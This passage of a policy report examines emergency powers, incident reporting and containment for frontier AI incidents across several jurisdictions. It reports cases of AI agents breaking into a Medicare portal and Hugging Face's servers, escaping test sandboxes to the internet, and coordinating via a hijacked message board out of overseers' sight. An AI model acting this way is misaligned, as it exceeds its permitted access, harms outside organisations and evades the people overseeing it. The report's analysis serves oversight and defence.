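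The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon, committing a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. These orders have no exclusion for testing, so they could have reached the unreleased model in July. But the Secretary would have needed evidence that agents that had broken into one company were about to do far greater damage.

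When time is short, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning the developer. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, where the department must justify the order, and the Secretary has 30 days from the application to decide. If the developer and the Secretary both take all the time allowed, five days remain to replace the provisional order with a final one. If the department misses the deadline, it needs materially different facts to issue the same order again. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

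An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knows of the order and helps continue what it forbids. A cloud provider that knowingly kept a suspended training run going would break the law. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and every day counts as a separate violation. Wilful violators could also go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would not bind thieves running a stolen copy without the developer's cooperation, so the government would still need police powers against them.

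The two bills conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to it, so if Congress passed both bills as introduced, Homeland Security could order a shutdown because a model had hidden something from its monitors, but might lose that power if its main reason was an impending catastrophe. Congress would have to choose a lead department or write a rule for handing over responsibility from one department to another.

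Neither bill was law at the start of December 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It also reported that Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted the bill passed before the new Congress begins in January. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte.

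The main dispute is over state laws. The original bill was aimed at state laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan's November outline would instead keep any state law that protects people better than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves that version's chances in Congress, but Trump can still veto it.

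A third bill, the American AI Security Act, covers models before their release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a new model, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The review might keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would not help with an incident during training or testing, which can happen before the review.

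### The European Union

The EU already has binding powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Act has placed duties on their providers since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

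These powers suit a regulator building a case. The Commission would normally ask for information first, evaluate the model if the answers left doubts, and perhaps open a structured dialogue with the provider before requiring anything. The provider ordinarily gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission makes a decision against it. The Commission can shorten this period in urgent cases, but it would still need enough evidence to defend the decision in court, and someone with authority to sign it would have to be available, even at a weekend. The Commission could probably help in the delay stage of an incident that allows days for a response, but would depend on the provider's cooperation if there were only hours.

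The act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the EU would face much the same problem as the US if an unreleased model caused a breach. The EU's network security directive, known as NIS2, is more useful for stopping a computing job. It requires member states to let their cybersecurity authorities give binding instructions to important cloud and data-centre companies to prevent or remedy an incident. Each national authority has to act for its own territory, so stopping an agent running in Ireland, Sweden and Germany might require three orders.

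### The United Kingdom

UK ministers have no dedicated power to order an AI company to do anything in an emergency. The nearest substitute is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an emergency threatens serious damage to people, the environment or the country's security, the Act allows the government to make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. The emergency must have begun or be about to occur. The regulations must be urgently needed, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

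No government has used this power, even during the pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new act. Officials would therefore be drafting untried regulations about an unfamiliar technology with little time left to respond. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has argued for new emergency powers over AI. Speed is a good reason to have them, because a standing power would let officials draft the orders, identify the companies and rehearse the procedure in advance. Under the 2004 act, officials must wait for an emergency before they can make any regulations.

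The government usually holds that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point where people use it. A medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool better than a central AI agency could, but an unreleased model falls under no such regulator because nobody is yet using it in the ordinary sense. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, and two years later it still had not introduced a bill to do so. A separate cybersecurity bill, as introduced in November 2025, would allow ministers to direct regulated organisations, including large data centres, on national security grounds. This could give ministers the missing power to stop a computing job without a new AI law.

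The UK also has a command structure for any major emergency. A lead department handles the response, and ministers meet in COBR, the Cabinet Office's crisis committee, when several departments have to act. The government could name the lead department for an AI emergency in advance without legislation.

### China

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. These phases resemble a security team's incident response cycle more than they resemble containment, delay and mitigation. The law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public security. It has no separate category for AI, so officials would have to treat an AI incident as one of these four types.

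Once they had, they could control sites, requisition equipment and restrict activities without needing an AI law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also let regulators demand explanations from providers and suspend their services. In 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee added a technical guide that advises companies on how to prepare for and handle emergencies at generative AI services, but the guide isn't a law.

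On paper, then, Chinese officials can act faster than their Western counterparts. But they can't use their powers until they learn of an incident, and the early weeks of Covid-19 suggest that people may be slow to report bad news to a government that can punish them for it. In January 2020, the mayor of Wuhan said that his government could disclose information about the outbreak only with authorisation from above, and the city's police had reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues.

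### Broad powers or narrow ones

A broad emergency power lets officials deal with hazards that nobody foresaw. The Kill Switch bill shows the danger of drafting one too narrowly, because it excludes tests and so may not cover a breach that happened just before its sponsors announced it. But a broad power is also easier to abuse. A government that can switch off a model could use the threat to extract favours from its owner, or suspend a service that helps its critics. Sceptics of emergency powers, including the libertarian Cato Institute, favour narrow triggers, time limits and outside review.

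The pandemic gave supporters of emergency powers their own reason to want limits on them, because courts ended several measures that they found had no sound legal basis. In May 2020, Wisconsin's Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order because the official who issued it had not followed the procedure for making rules. The order ended at once, with no statewide replacement ready, and some bars opened that evening. In October 2020, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the 1945 law behind many of the governor's orders was unconstitutional because it gave her too much legislative power. In August 2021, the US Supreme Court ended a national ban on evictions, which the government had based on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination.

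Governments lost these cases because they had stretched an old law or skipped a procedure, not because judges rejected all emergency measures. An administration that used export law to stop a training run inside the United States would face the same risk. If a court suspended the order a week later, the developer could restart the run before anyone had established that it was safe. The order would be more likely to survive in court if a narrower law clearly authorised it.

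Pennsylvania voters also reacted, amending their constitution in May 2021 so that a governor's disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The amendment applies to every kind of disaster, including floods, so public anger over one emergency can weaken the response to the next.

Time limits and court review matter most for orders that would do great harm if mistaken, such as closing a data centre that hospitals also use. A judge should review an order like that within days. Of the American bills, the AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for its orders. The FRONTIER Act sets one, but it bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the developer makes a constitutional claim. A mistaken provisional order could therefore stop a company's main model for up to 45 days without an ordinary court challenge.

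The emergency provisions of both bills do not cover compensation for a developer or its customers if the government makes a mistake. Compensation would give companies less reason to fight an order, but the public would then pay for emergencies caused by careless developers. Legislators could limit it to developers that had followed the required safety practices.

### When an incident crosses a border

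Even a well-drafted order generally has no legal force abroad. If an American AI agent copies itself to a server in Shanghai, the US government can't order the Chinese cloud provider to delete the copy, and breaking into the server to delete it might look like an attack.

In September 2026, after talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel gives neither side authority over the other's companies, but it could let one warn the other and ask for help. For the Shanghai server, a useful message might include the machine's address, the time of the transfer and the digital fingerprint of the weights file. It would not need to include the flaw the agent exploited, and the American side would probably not want to reveal it, because Chinese hackers could exploit it too.

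Even when a channel exists, the other government may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Trust would be low in an AI incident too, since each side might suspect that the other had released the agent deliberately. Exchanging routine messages would test the channel and help staff get to know each other before they have to discuss an attack.

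Chatham House, the international affairs institute in London, has proposed protocols for incidents of this kind. Unlike a hotline, a protocol can specify which events a state must report, how quickly the other state must reply and what it may do with the information. States negotiated a notification convention for nuclear accidents in 1986, within months of the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a government to warn countries that the radiation could reach. Deciding whom to warn is harder for AI, because an agent on the internet could reach almost any country.

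The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' confidential reports from freedom of information requests, but it doesn't say whether officials may share them with a foreign government. Lawyers could therefore delay a warning to another country while they decide what it may include. Congress could expressly allow officials to share the technical details that the other country needs to protect itself.

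Friendly countries already cooperate to some extent through the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose members include the United States, the UK, Australia and most of the EU, but not China. Each member must staff a contact point around the clock and help the others preserve computer evidence quickly. The convention deals with crime and evidence, so it does not cover requests to stop a computing job, but the contact points could pass such requests on.

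### When the developer is abroad

Most governments would face a frontier AI incident with no frontier developer in their territory. Australia, for example, uses American models heavily and has capable security agencies and modern laws, but none of the leading developers has its headquarters there. If an American company's agent began attacking Australian hospitals, the government could ask the company to stop it, but could not send inspectors to California.

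Australia can act on whatever the agent uses inside the country. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the home affairs minister can authorise orders to operators of essential services, including many data centres, during a serious incident. The orders can require operators to provide information or take specific actions. As a last resort in a cyber incident, the government's signals agency can step in if the prime minister and defence minister agree. These powers should be enough to stop an agent on a server in Sydney.

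Blocking an agent that runs abroad is less precise. Australian agencies can ask internet providers to block an address, but many services may share it. In 2013, the corporate regulator tried to block fraudulent websites this way and accidentally cut off about 250,000 other sites, most of them with little or no content. If an agent sent its traffic through a large cloud company, blocking that company's addresses could harm Australian hospitals more than the agent had.

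Information is easier to obtain. An agreement with the United States, in force since 2024, allows Australian authorities to demand data directly from American companies when investigating serious crime. But it doesn't let them order a company to restrict a model, and it may not apply if no person has committed a crime.

Australia also depends on US government decisions that it has no part in. The export controls of June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the two models for everyone. An Australian agency that relied on one of them to find software flaws would have lost access to it without any decision by the Australian government.

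Calls for an Australian AI crisis plan make sense for this reason. Such a plan could name the minister in charge, list the orders that Australian law already allows, and identify the services that would fail if a foreign model went offline. Its most important part may be an agreement, signed with the main developers before any incident, that specifies whom Australian officials can call at night and what the company will do when they ask. A government with many users but no developers can make such an agreement a condition of its contracts, which gives it some leverage that its laws don't.

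## Reporting an incident and deciding to act

A list of people to call at night is useful only once somebody has noticed a problem and decided to report it. In the two best-documented cases of 2026, news of an AI agent's intrusion took months to reach the government or the public.

### From a log entry to a declaration

Suppose a log shows a test agent connecting to an address it isn't allowed to reach. The engineer on duty looks for an innocent explanation, such as a colleague having changed the settings. An engineer who finds none tells the developer's incident lead, who can stop the job and notify the government. A government duty desk passes the report to technical staff at a security agency or AI institute. They check whether the event really happened, whether it is still going on and whether the agent has reached anyone else. An official with legal authority then decides whether to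 declare an emergency.

Confirming an incident is a different job from declaring an emergency. Technical staff can estimate how likely it is that the alarm is real, but an official has to weigh that likelihood against the damage a response would do, such as closing a data centre. If the same people have to make both judgements, they may hold a report back until they are certain. No American or British law makes a particular official responsible for declaring an AI emergency, so the president or ministers would have to do it under general emergency laws.

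The developer isn't always the first to notice an incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers out of its own research systems during a test of an OpenAI model. Meta learned that its model had broken into an outside service only when the contractor running the test told the company. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the US agencies suggested in October that detection could be made less dependent on luck by planting canaries, which are decoys, such as fake passwords, that raise an alarm when an agent outside its bounds touches them.

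### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on documents that a minister released in November, from which each step can be timed.

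| Step | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 19 September | 92 |
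| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Its notification email went to a mailbox for tips from the public about security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia looked at it for almost 36 hours. After the weekend, the agency's security team confirmed the flaw on the Tuesday and rated the incident "low" in impact.

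That rating was fair as a measure of damage, since the agent had taken no personal information, but it did not cover whether the same agent had broken into other government systems. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, 12 days after the email. On 19 September, the agency's security chief told the minister's office that he had not yet contacted the AI Safety Institute, because his team had been treating the case as an ordinary cyber incident.

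Governments can also be slow to report their own breaches. Federal auditors found that Services Australia took at least 50 days to notify the privacy regulator of 117 of 165 data breaches, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

### The Irregular tests

Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for developers, ran hacking exercises against fictional companies in May 2026. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into real systems. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. The developers disclosed the intrusions one by one over seven weeks, ending with Google in September.

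Constantin argues that the four apparent breakouts were largely one problem at one supplier. That problem explains why the models had internet access, but not what they did with it. The public at first saw the incidents as seemingly unrelated failures. Constantin's news site, The Next Web, reported in August that one contractor was behind the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases, but Irregular did not confirm that all four companies' cases were the same issue until after Google's disclosure in September.

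Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, says Google had seen no need for a public statement because its Gemini model had done no damage. In one test, an invented company had the same name as a real one, and the model guessed the real company's password. In two others, it found login details in public code. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the target as real, and that it had made sure the three companies were notified.

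### What should count as an incident

Google's decision shows how a test based on harm works. Such a test spares officials from reports of trivial events and is easy for the public to understand. But an agent that breaks in and does nothing more has revealed the same weakness in its supervision as one that goes on to delete everything.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, proposes a test that applies before any harm occurs. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Its main claim might be that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Narrower claims would support this, for instance that the system can't help a technically skilled person without security training to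 find and exploit software flaws. Each narrower claim would need evidence, such as an experiment in which novices who used the system did no better than novices who didn't.

After release, any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would coordinate containment if necessary. Once the immediate danger had passed, it could examine the system and its logs to find the cause, then order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

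In Ortega's example, a developer discovers that someone has used its system to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The developer had claimed in its safety case that nobody could get around the system's safeguards. The emails weaken that claim, so the developer calls the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the grid's staff before anyone loses power.

The main alternative comes from the OECD, which defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" harms such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This already covers near-misses, so Ortega's objection is mainly about speed. An engineer on night duty may not know whether an attack on a water treatment plant could plausibly become a disaster. Checking the event against a written claim should be quicker, because the company's experts did most of the thinking in advance.

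Other dangerous industries must also report certain events whether or not they cause harm. In 2024, a US nuclear plant reported that a secondary containment system had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. American laboratories must report within 24 hours when certain genetically engineered organisms escape containment, even if nobody is ill.

The proposal's weak point is that the developer writes the claims it will be judged against. Ortega acknowledges that this gives the developer a reason to claim as little as possible. He suggests the agency could insist on broad claims, such as "this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk". But then the engineer has to decide at night what is unacceptable, which is hardly easier than deciding what is plausible.

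Ortega also leaves open how much evidence is needed to "weaken" a claim. People regularly find new ways around the safeguards of popular models, and if each one counted, the agency could receive far more reports than it could read. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) recognises that too wide a definition could create unnecessary alarms. The proposal also covers only systems that the public can use, so it would have missed the Medicare agent, although Ortega notes that developers could write safety cases for internal use too.

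A short list of events that every developer must report, whatever the harm, would avoid much of this. It could include an agent reaching an outside computer without permission, copying model weights or disabling a monitor. The US definition of a control incident already works roughly this way, but reporting under it is voluntary. National security cases would still be useful for events nobody thought to list.

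### The legal deadlines

California has a reporting deadline in force, New York has enacted one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU combines a legal duty to report with deadlines from a voluntary code.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | The developer becomes aware that its model caused a serious incident, or has reason to suspect it |
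| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours in the same case | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | The European Commission's AI Office |

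California and New York set their reporting deadlines in statute. Counsel Stack reproduces California's law, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) reproduces New York's. The EU's AI Act requires only that developers report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice for general-purpose models sets the number of days. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers have a good reason to follow it because, as CSET explains, regulators will assume that companies following the code comply with the act.

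The event that starts a reporting deadline may matter more than the deadline's length. A developer in California could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident while it is still validating the facts, which is how OpenAI explained its delay. New York's wording makes that argument much harder. The EU code also discourages waiting. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a developer missing some information should say so in its first report and send what it knows.

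Other reporting duties are not yet in force. A 2022 law will require US operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the rule to implement it was still awaiting White House approval in November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days to report. In a September letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked the AI minister whether the existing reporting requirements were adequate.

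### Which deadline would have helped

If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, any of these time limits would have led to a warning before the email of 10 September.

| Time limit | Last day to report | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (Ortega's proposal) | 13 August | 28 |
| 72 hours (New York) | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 |

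However, probably none of them would have applied. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee staff summarised as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases that risk, but nothing published about the Medicare agent suggests that it did so. New York's law was not yet in force, and the EU's rules largely exclude models that are not on the market.

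The report would also have gone to California officials rather than to Australia. California's statute lets officials forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Australia could have closed the portal about four weeks sooner under a rule that set a 24-hour or 72-hour deadline, covered internal models, applied whether or not there was harm, and required the developer to tell the victim directly. No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had apparently not yet noticed the breach. Noticing it sooner would have required better monitoring.

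In the Irregular case, the same rule would have given one agency four reports by early August, and the agency could have seen within days that they had a common cause. The public might still have waited until September, since both states exempt such reports from their public records laws. The rule also would not have shortened the two months between the tests and Irregular's warning, because these duties apply to developers and not to their contractors. Participants in NIST's May workshop called for stronger contract terms on notifying customers about incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. For example, a developer could require a contractor to report within a day if a test that should be offline connects to the internet.

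### Acting on an alarm that is probably false

A faster report will usually be a less certain one, so officials need a way to decide before they know whether the alarm is real. A simple rule is to act when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *L* is the loss from a real incident if nobody acts, *r* is the share of that loss that acting now would avert, and *C* is the cost of acting. Suppose, with invented figures here and in the rest of this example, that stopping a group of computing jobs costs $50 million. A real incident would cost $10 billion, and stopping the jobs now would avert half of that. The threshold is

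*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*) = $50 million / (0.5 × $10 billion) = 1%

So officials should stop the jobs if there is more than a 1% chance that the alarm is real.

To estimate that chance, they need to know how often the monitoring system is wrong and how rare real incidents are. Suppose that one suspicious case in 1,000 is real, and that the system catches 95% of real incidents and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are real and set off 95 alarms. The other 99,900 are harmless and set off 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 8.7%, are real.

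More than nine in ten such alarms will be false, but an official should still act on them, because the 8.7% chance that an alarm is real is well above the 1% threshold. Stopping the jobs costs $50 million and averts an average of $434 million in losses. That decision is hard to defend in public after a false alarm, so ministers should approve the rule before an incident occurs.

The answer depends heavily on *L*. If a real incident would cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the threshold rises to 10%, and the same alarm no longer justifies stopping the jobs. A developer may face that higher threshold even when the country doesn't. If it would pay the full cost of a shutdown but only a tenth of a $10 billion loss, its own *L* is $1 billion. It can sensibly carry on when the government would want it to stop, so the government needs to hear about the alarm and make its own decision.

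The threshold for reporting should be far lower than the threshold for acting. If a report costs $100,000 in staff time and the early warning averts 5% of a $10 billion loss, reporting is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds one in 5,000.

Officials can also check before acting. A second positive result, from an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first, would raise the probability from 8.7% to about 90%. Acting at once has an expected net benefit of $384 million. Waiting for the check raises this to $408 million if the check takes no time, because it avoids nearly all the needless shutdowns. But if the hazard spreads during the check so that acting afterwards averts only 40% of the loss, the expected net benefit of waiting falls to $325 million. The two options break even when acting after the check averts about 47% of the loss, so even a small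 loss of effectiveness makes it better to act first and check afterwards.

### False alarms and measures that nobody can undo

The rule so far treats each alarm separately, but a false alarm also affects the response to the next one. Cloud providers that have stopped customers' jobs over a false alarm may be slower to stop them again. If that delay halves the share of the loss that a shutdown averts, from 50% to 25%, the threshold doubles from 1% to 2%.

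Officials can also count the lost trust as a cost, *F*, which they pay only when the alarm turns out to be false. The rule then becomes: act when *p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*. The threshold is

*p* = (*C* + *F*) / (*r* × *L* + *F*)

If each false alarm does $200 million of damage to future cooperation, the threshold for acting is 4.8% with willing providers and 9.3% with reluctant ones. With reluctant providers, an alarm with an 8.7% chance of being real no longer justifies acting. A government can reduce *F*, and so keep the threshold down, by compensating customers quickly and explaining why it acted.

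A run of false alarms doesn't by itself show that the monitoring system is bad. If each alarm has an 8.7% chance of being real, there is a 16% chance that 20 in a row will all be false. The chance of 50 false alarms in a row is only about 1%, so if that happens, officials should suspect that real incidents are rarer or the system is less accurate than they thought.

Irreversible measures need a much higher threshold. Suspending a model for a day costs some revenue, but deleting every copy destroys an expensive product and perhaps the evidence of what went wrong. If deletion costs $2 billion and would avert the same half of the loss, the threshold is 40%, even without counting lost trust. The 8.7% probability after the first alarm justifies stopping the jobs but not deleting the model. A positive second check would raise the probability to about 90%, which would justify both.

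Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Once an agent has sent a model's weights to an unknown server, the developer may never get them back, so *r* can fall from a half to almost nothing within minutes. If an alarm suggests such a transfer is in progress, the engineer on duty should be able to cut the connection without asking anyone. Officials can decide afterwards whether to restore it.

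## Containing an incident at its source

An engineer can cut an agent's connection in seconds, but that is only a small part of containment. Responders also have to deal with anything the agent left on other machines, and whatever made it misbehave will still be there when the developer restarts it.

### The order of work

Containment has eight steps, and each requires a decision under time pressure. If the team finds another affected machine during the search, it starts again at the first step in the table for that machine.

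| Step | Who acts | The choice |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Everyone, on their own machines | How much to save before stopping anything |
| Stop the activity | The developer, or the computing provider if the developer can't or won't | Stop at once, or watch briefly to learn the extent |
| Revoke credentials | Whichever company issued them | Cancel only those known to be stolen, or all that the agent could have reached |
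| Isolate affected systems | Whoever runs them | Which services people can do without |
| Find every place reached | The developer, provider and victims, comparing logs | When to stop searching |
| Remove the cause | The developer, and the makers of any flawed software | Repair only the flaw, or also change the model and its tasks |
| Verify | People who did not do the repair | What evidence is enough |
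| Restart | The developer's senior leaders, and the government if it ordered the stop | Restart everything, or a little at a time |

Responders should save evidence before stopping an agent, because stopping it can destroy that evidence. Switching off a machine erases its working memory. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop warned that rerunning an AI system may not reproduce what happened, because its outputs can differ under similar conditions. A cloud provider can often save a machine's memory and disk within minutes. If the agent is sending data out, responders should first disconnect the machine from the network, which stops the transfer and leaves the memory intact.

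The hardest choice is whether to stop the agent at once or watch it first. If responders stop only the copies they know about, others may keep running undetected, whereas watching for a while can show which machines the agent contacts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 copies exist and that responders can find half of them now, or 90% after watching for three hours. If they act now, 40 copies will remain. If they wait, 11 of about 113 copies will remain if the number doubles every six hours, but 512 of 5,120 will remain if it doubles every half hour.

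On these figures, watching the agent leaves fewer surviving copies only if it takes less than about 2.3 doubling times. This comparison does not include the harm the copies do in the meantime. Responders who don't know the doubling time should stop the agent. They can sometimes learn more by cutting its outside connections and letting it run in isolation, if they trust the isolation.

Only the company that issued a password or access token can cancel it, so a developer may need help from companies that don't yet know they are involved. A government can speed this up by warning those companies. Its other main jobs are to get a provider to act when the developer doesn't and, where the law allows, to order a shutdown.

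The owners of systems that an incident could affect need to decide in advance what they can isolate. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with incidents, recommends that owners work out which parts they can disconnect without breaking their service, and what would happen if they did nothing. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to.

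### What a developer can restrict

A developer that hosts its own model doesn't have to choose between leaving it alone and switching it off.

| Restriction, from mild to severe | What it can stop | Its drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Misuse by accounts the developer can identify | The culprits may open new accounts or steal some |
| Limits on rate | Attacks that need a great many requests | It only slows them, and it also slows large customers |
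| Removal of functions | A particular danger, such as running code or finding software flaws | Defenders lose the function too |
| Full withdrawal | Every use that goes through the developer's servers | Every customer loses the service, and copied weights keep running |

A rate limit mainly delays an attack. Suppose an attack needs 300,000 requests, and the attacker has 1,000 hijacked accounts that can each make 600 requests an hour. The attack takes half an hour. If the developer cuts the limit to 60 requests an hour, the attack takes five hours, which may be long enough to find the accounts.

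Removing a model's functions can hinder the people responding to an incident. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first gave the attack records to leading hosted models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Before a developer restricts a model's security functions, it should have a list of trusted responders who can keep using them.

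The milder restrictions also need preparation. A developer that hasn't built the means to restrict some users may have to restrict all of them, as Anthropic did under the export controls of June 2026. When time is short, it makes sense to start with a severe restriction and relax it as the facts become clear, as long as essential services don't depend on the model.

When a developer runs agents for its own research, containing them doesn't disrupt service to customers. The developer can take away an agent's tools, block its network access, end the test or lock up the model's weights. In July 2026 OpenAI took all of these steps, but too late to protect Hugging Face.

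### The Hugging Face breach

The agents had been leaving one another messages for two months by then. On 12 May, an agent in training couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note on an internal server that agents used to install software, asking for the file. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

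On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. The agents carried on until their traffic crashed the server late on 4 July.

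The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken over the server. The responders took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents set up a new message board that evening, and that by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

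On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. On 11 July, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's production machines, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of those machines. They then copied private code and data. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July.

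Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. The company closed the entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the break-in to the police. It told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's systems. Responders began stopping the tests that afternoon. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and the two companies realised from this that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

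| Interval | From and to (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First alert about the takeover, to taking the server offline | 27 June to 5 July | 8 days |
| Rebuilt server in service, to agents back on the internet | 6 July 01:16 to 8 July 00:06 | 47 hours |
| Agents back on the internet, to their first command on a Hugging Face machine | 8 July 00:06 to 11 July 16:07 | 3 days 16 hours |
| Last recorded action in the attack, to OpenAI's next alert | 13 July 14:14 to 19 July 12:03 | 5 days 22 hours |
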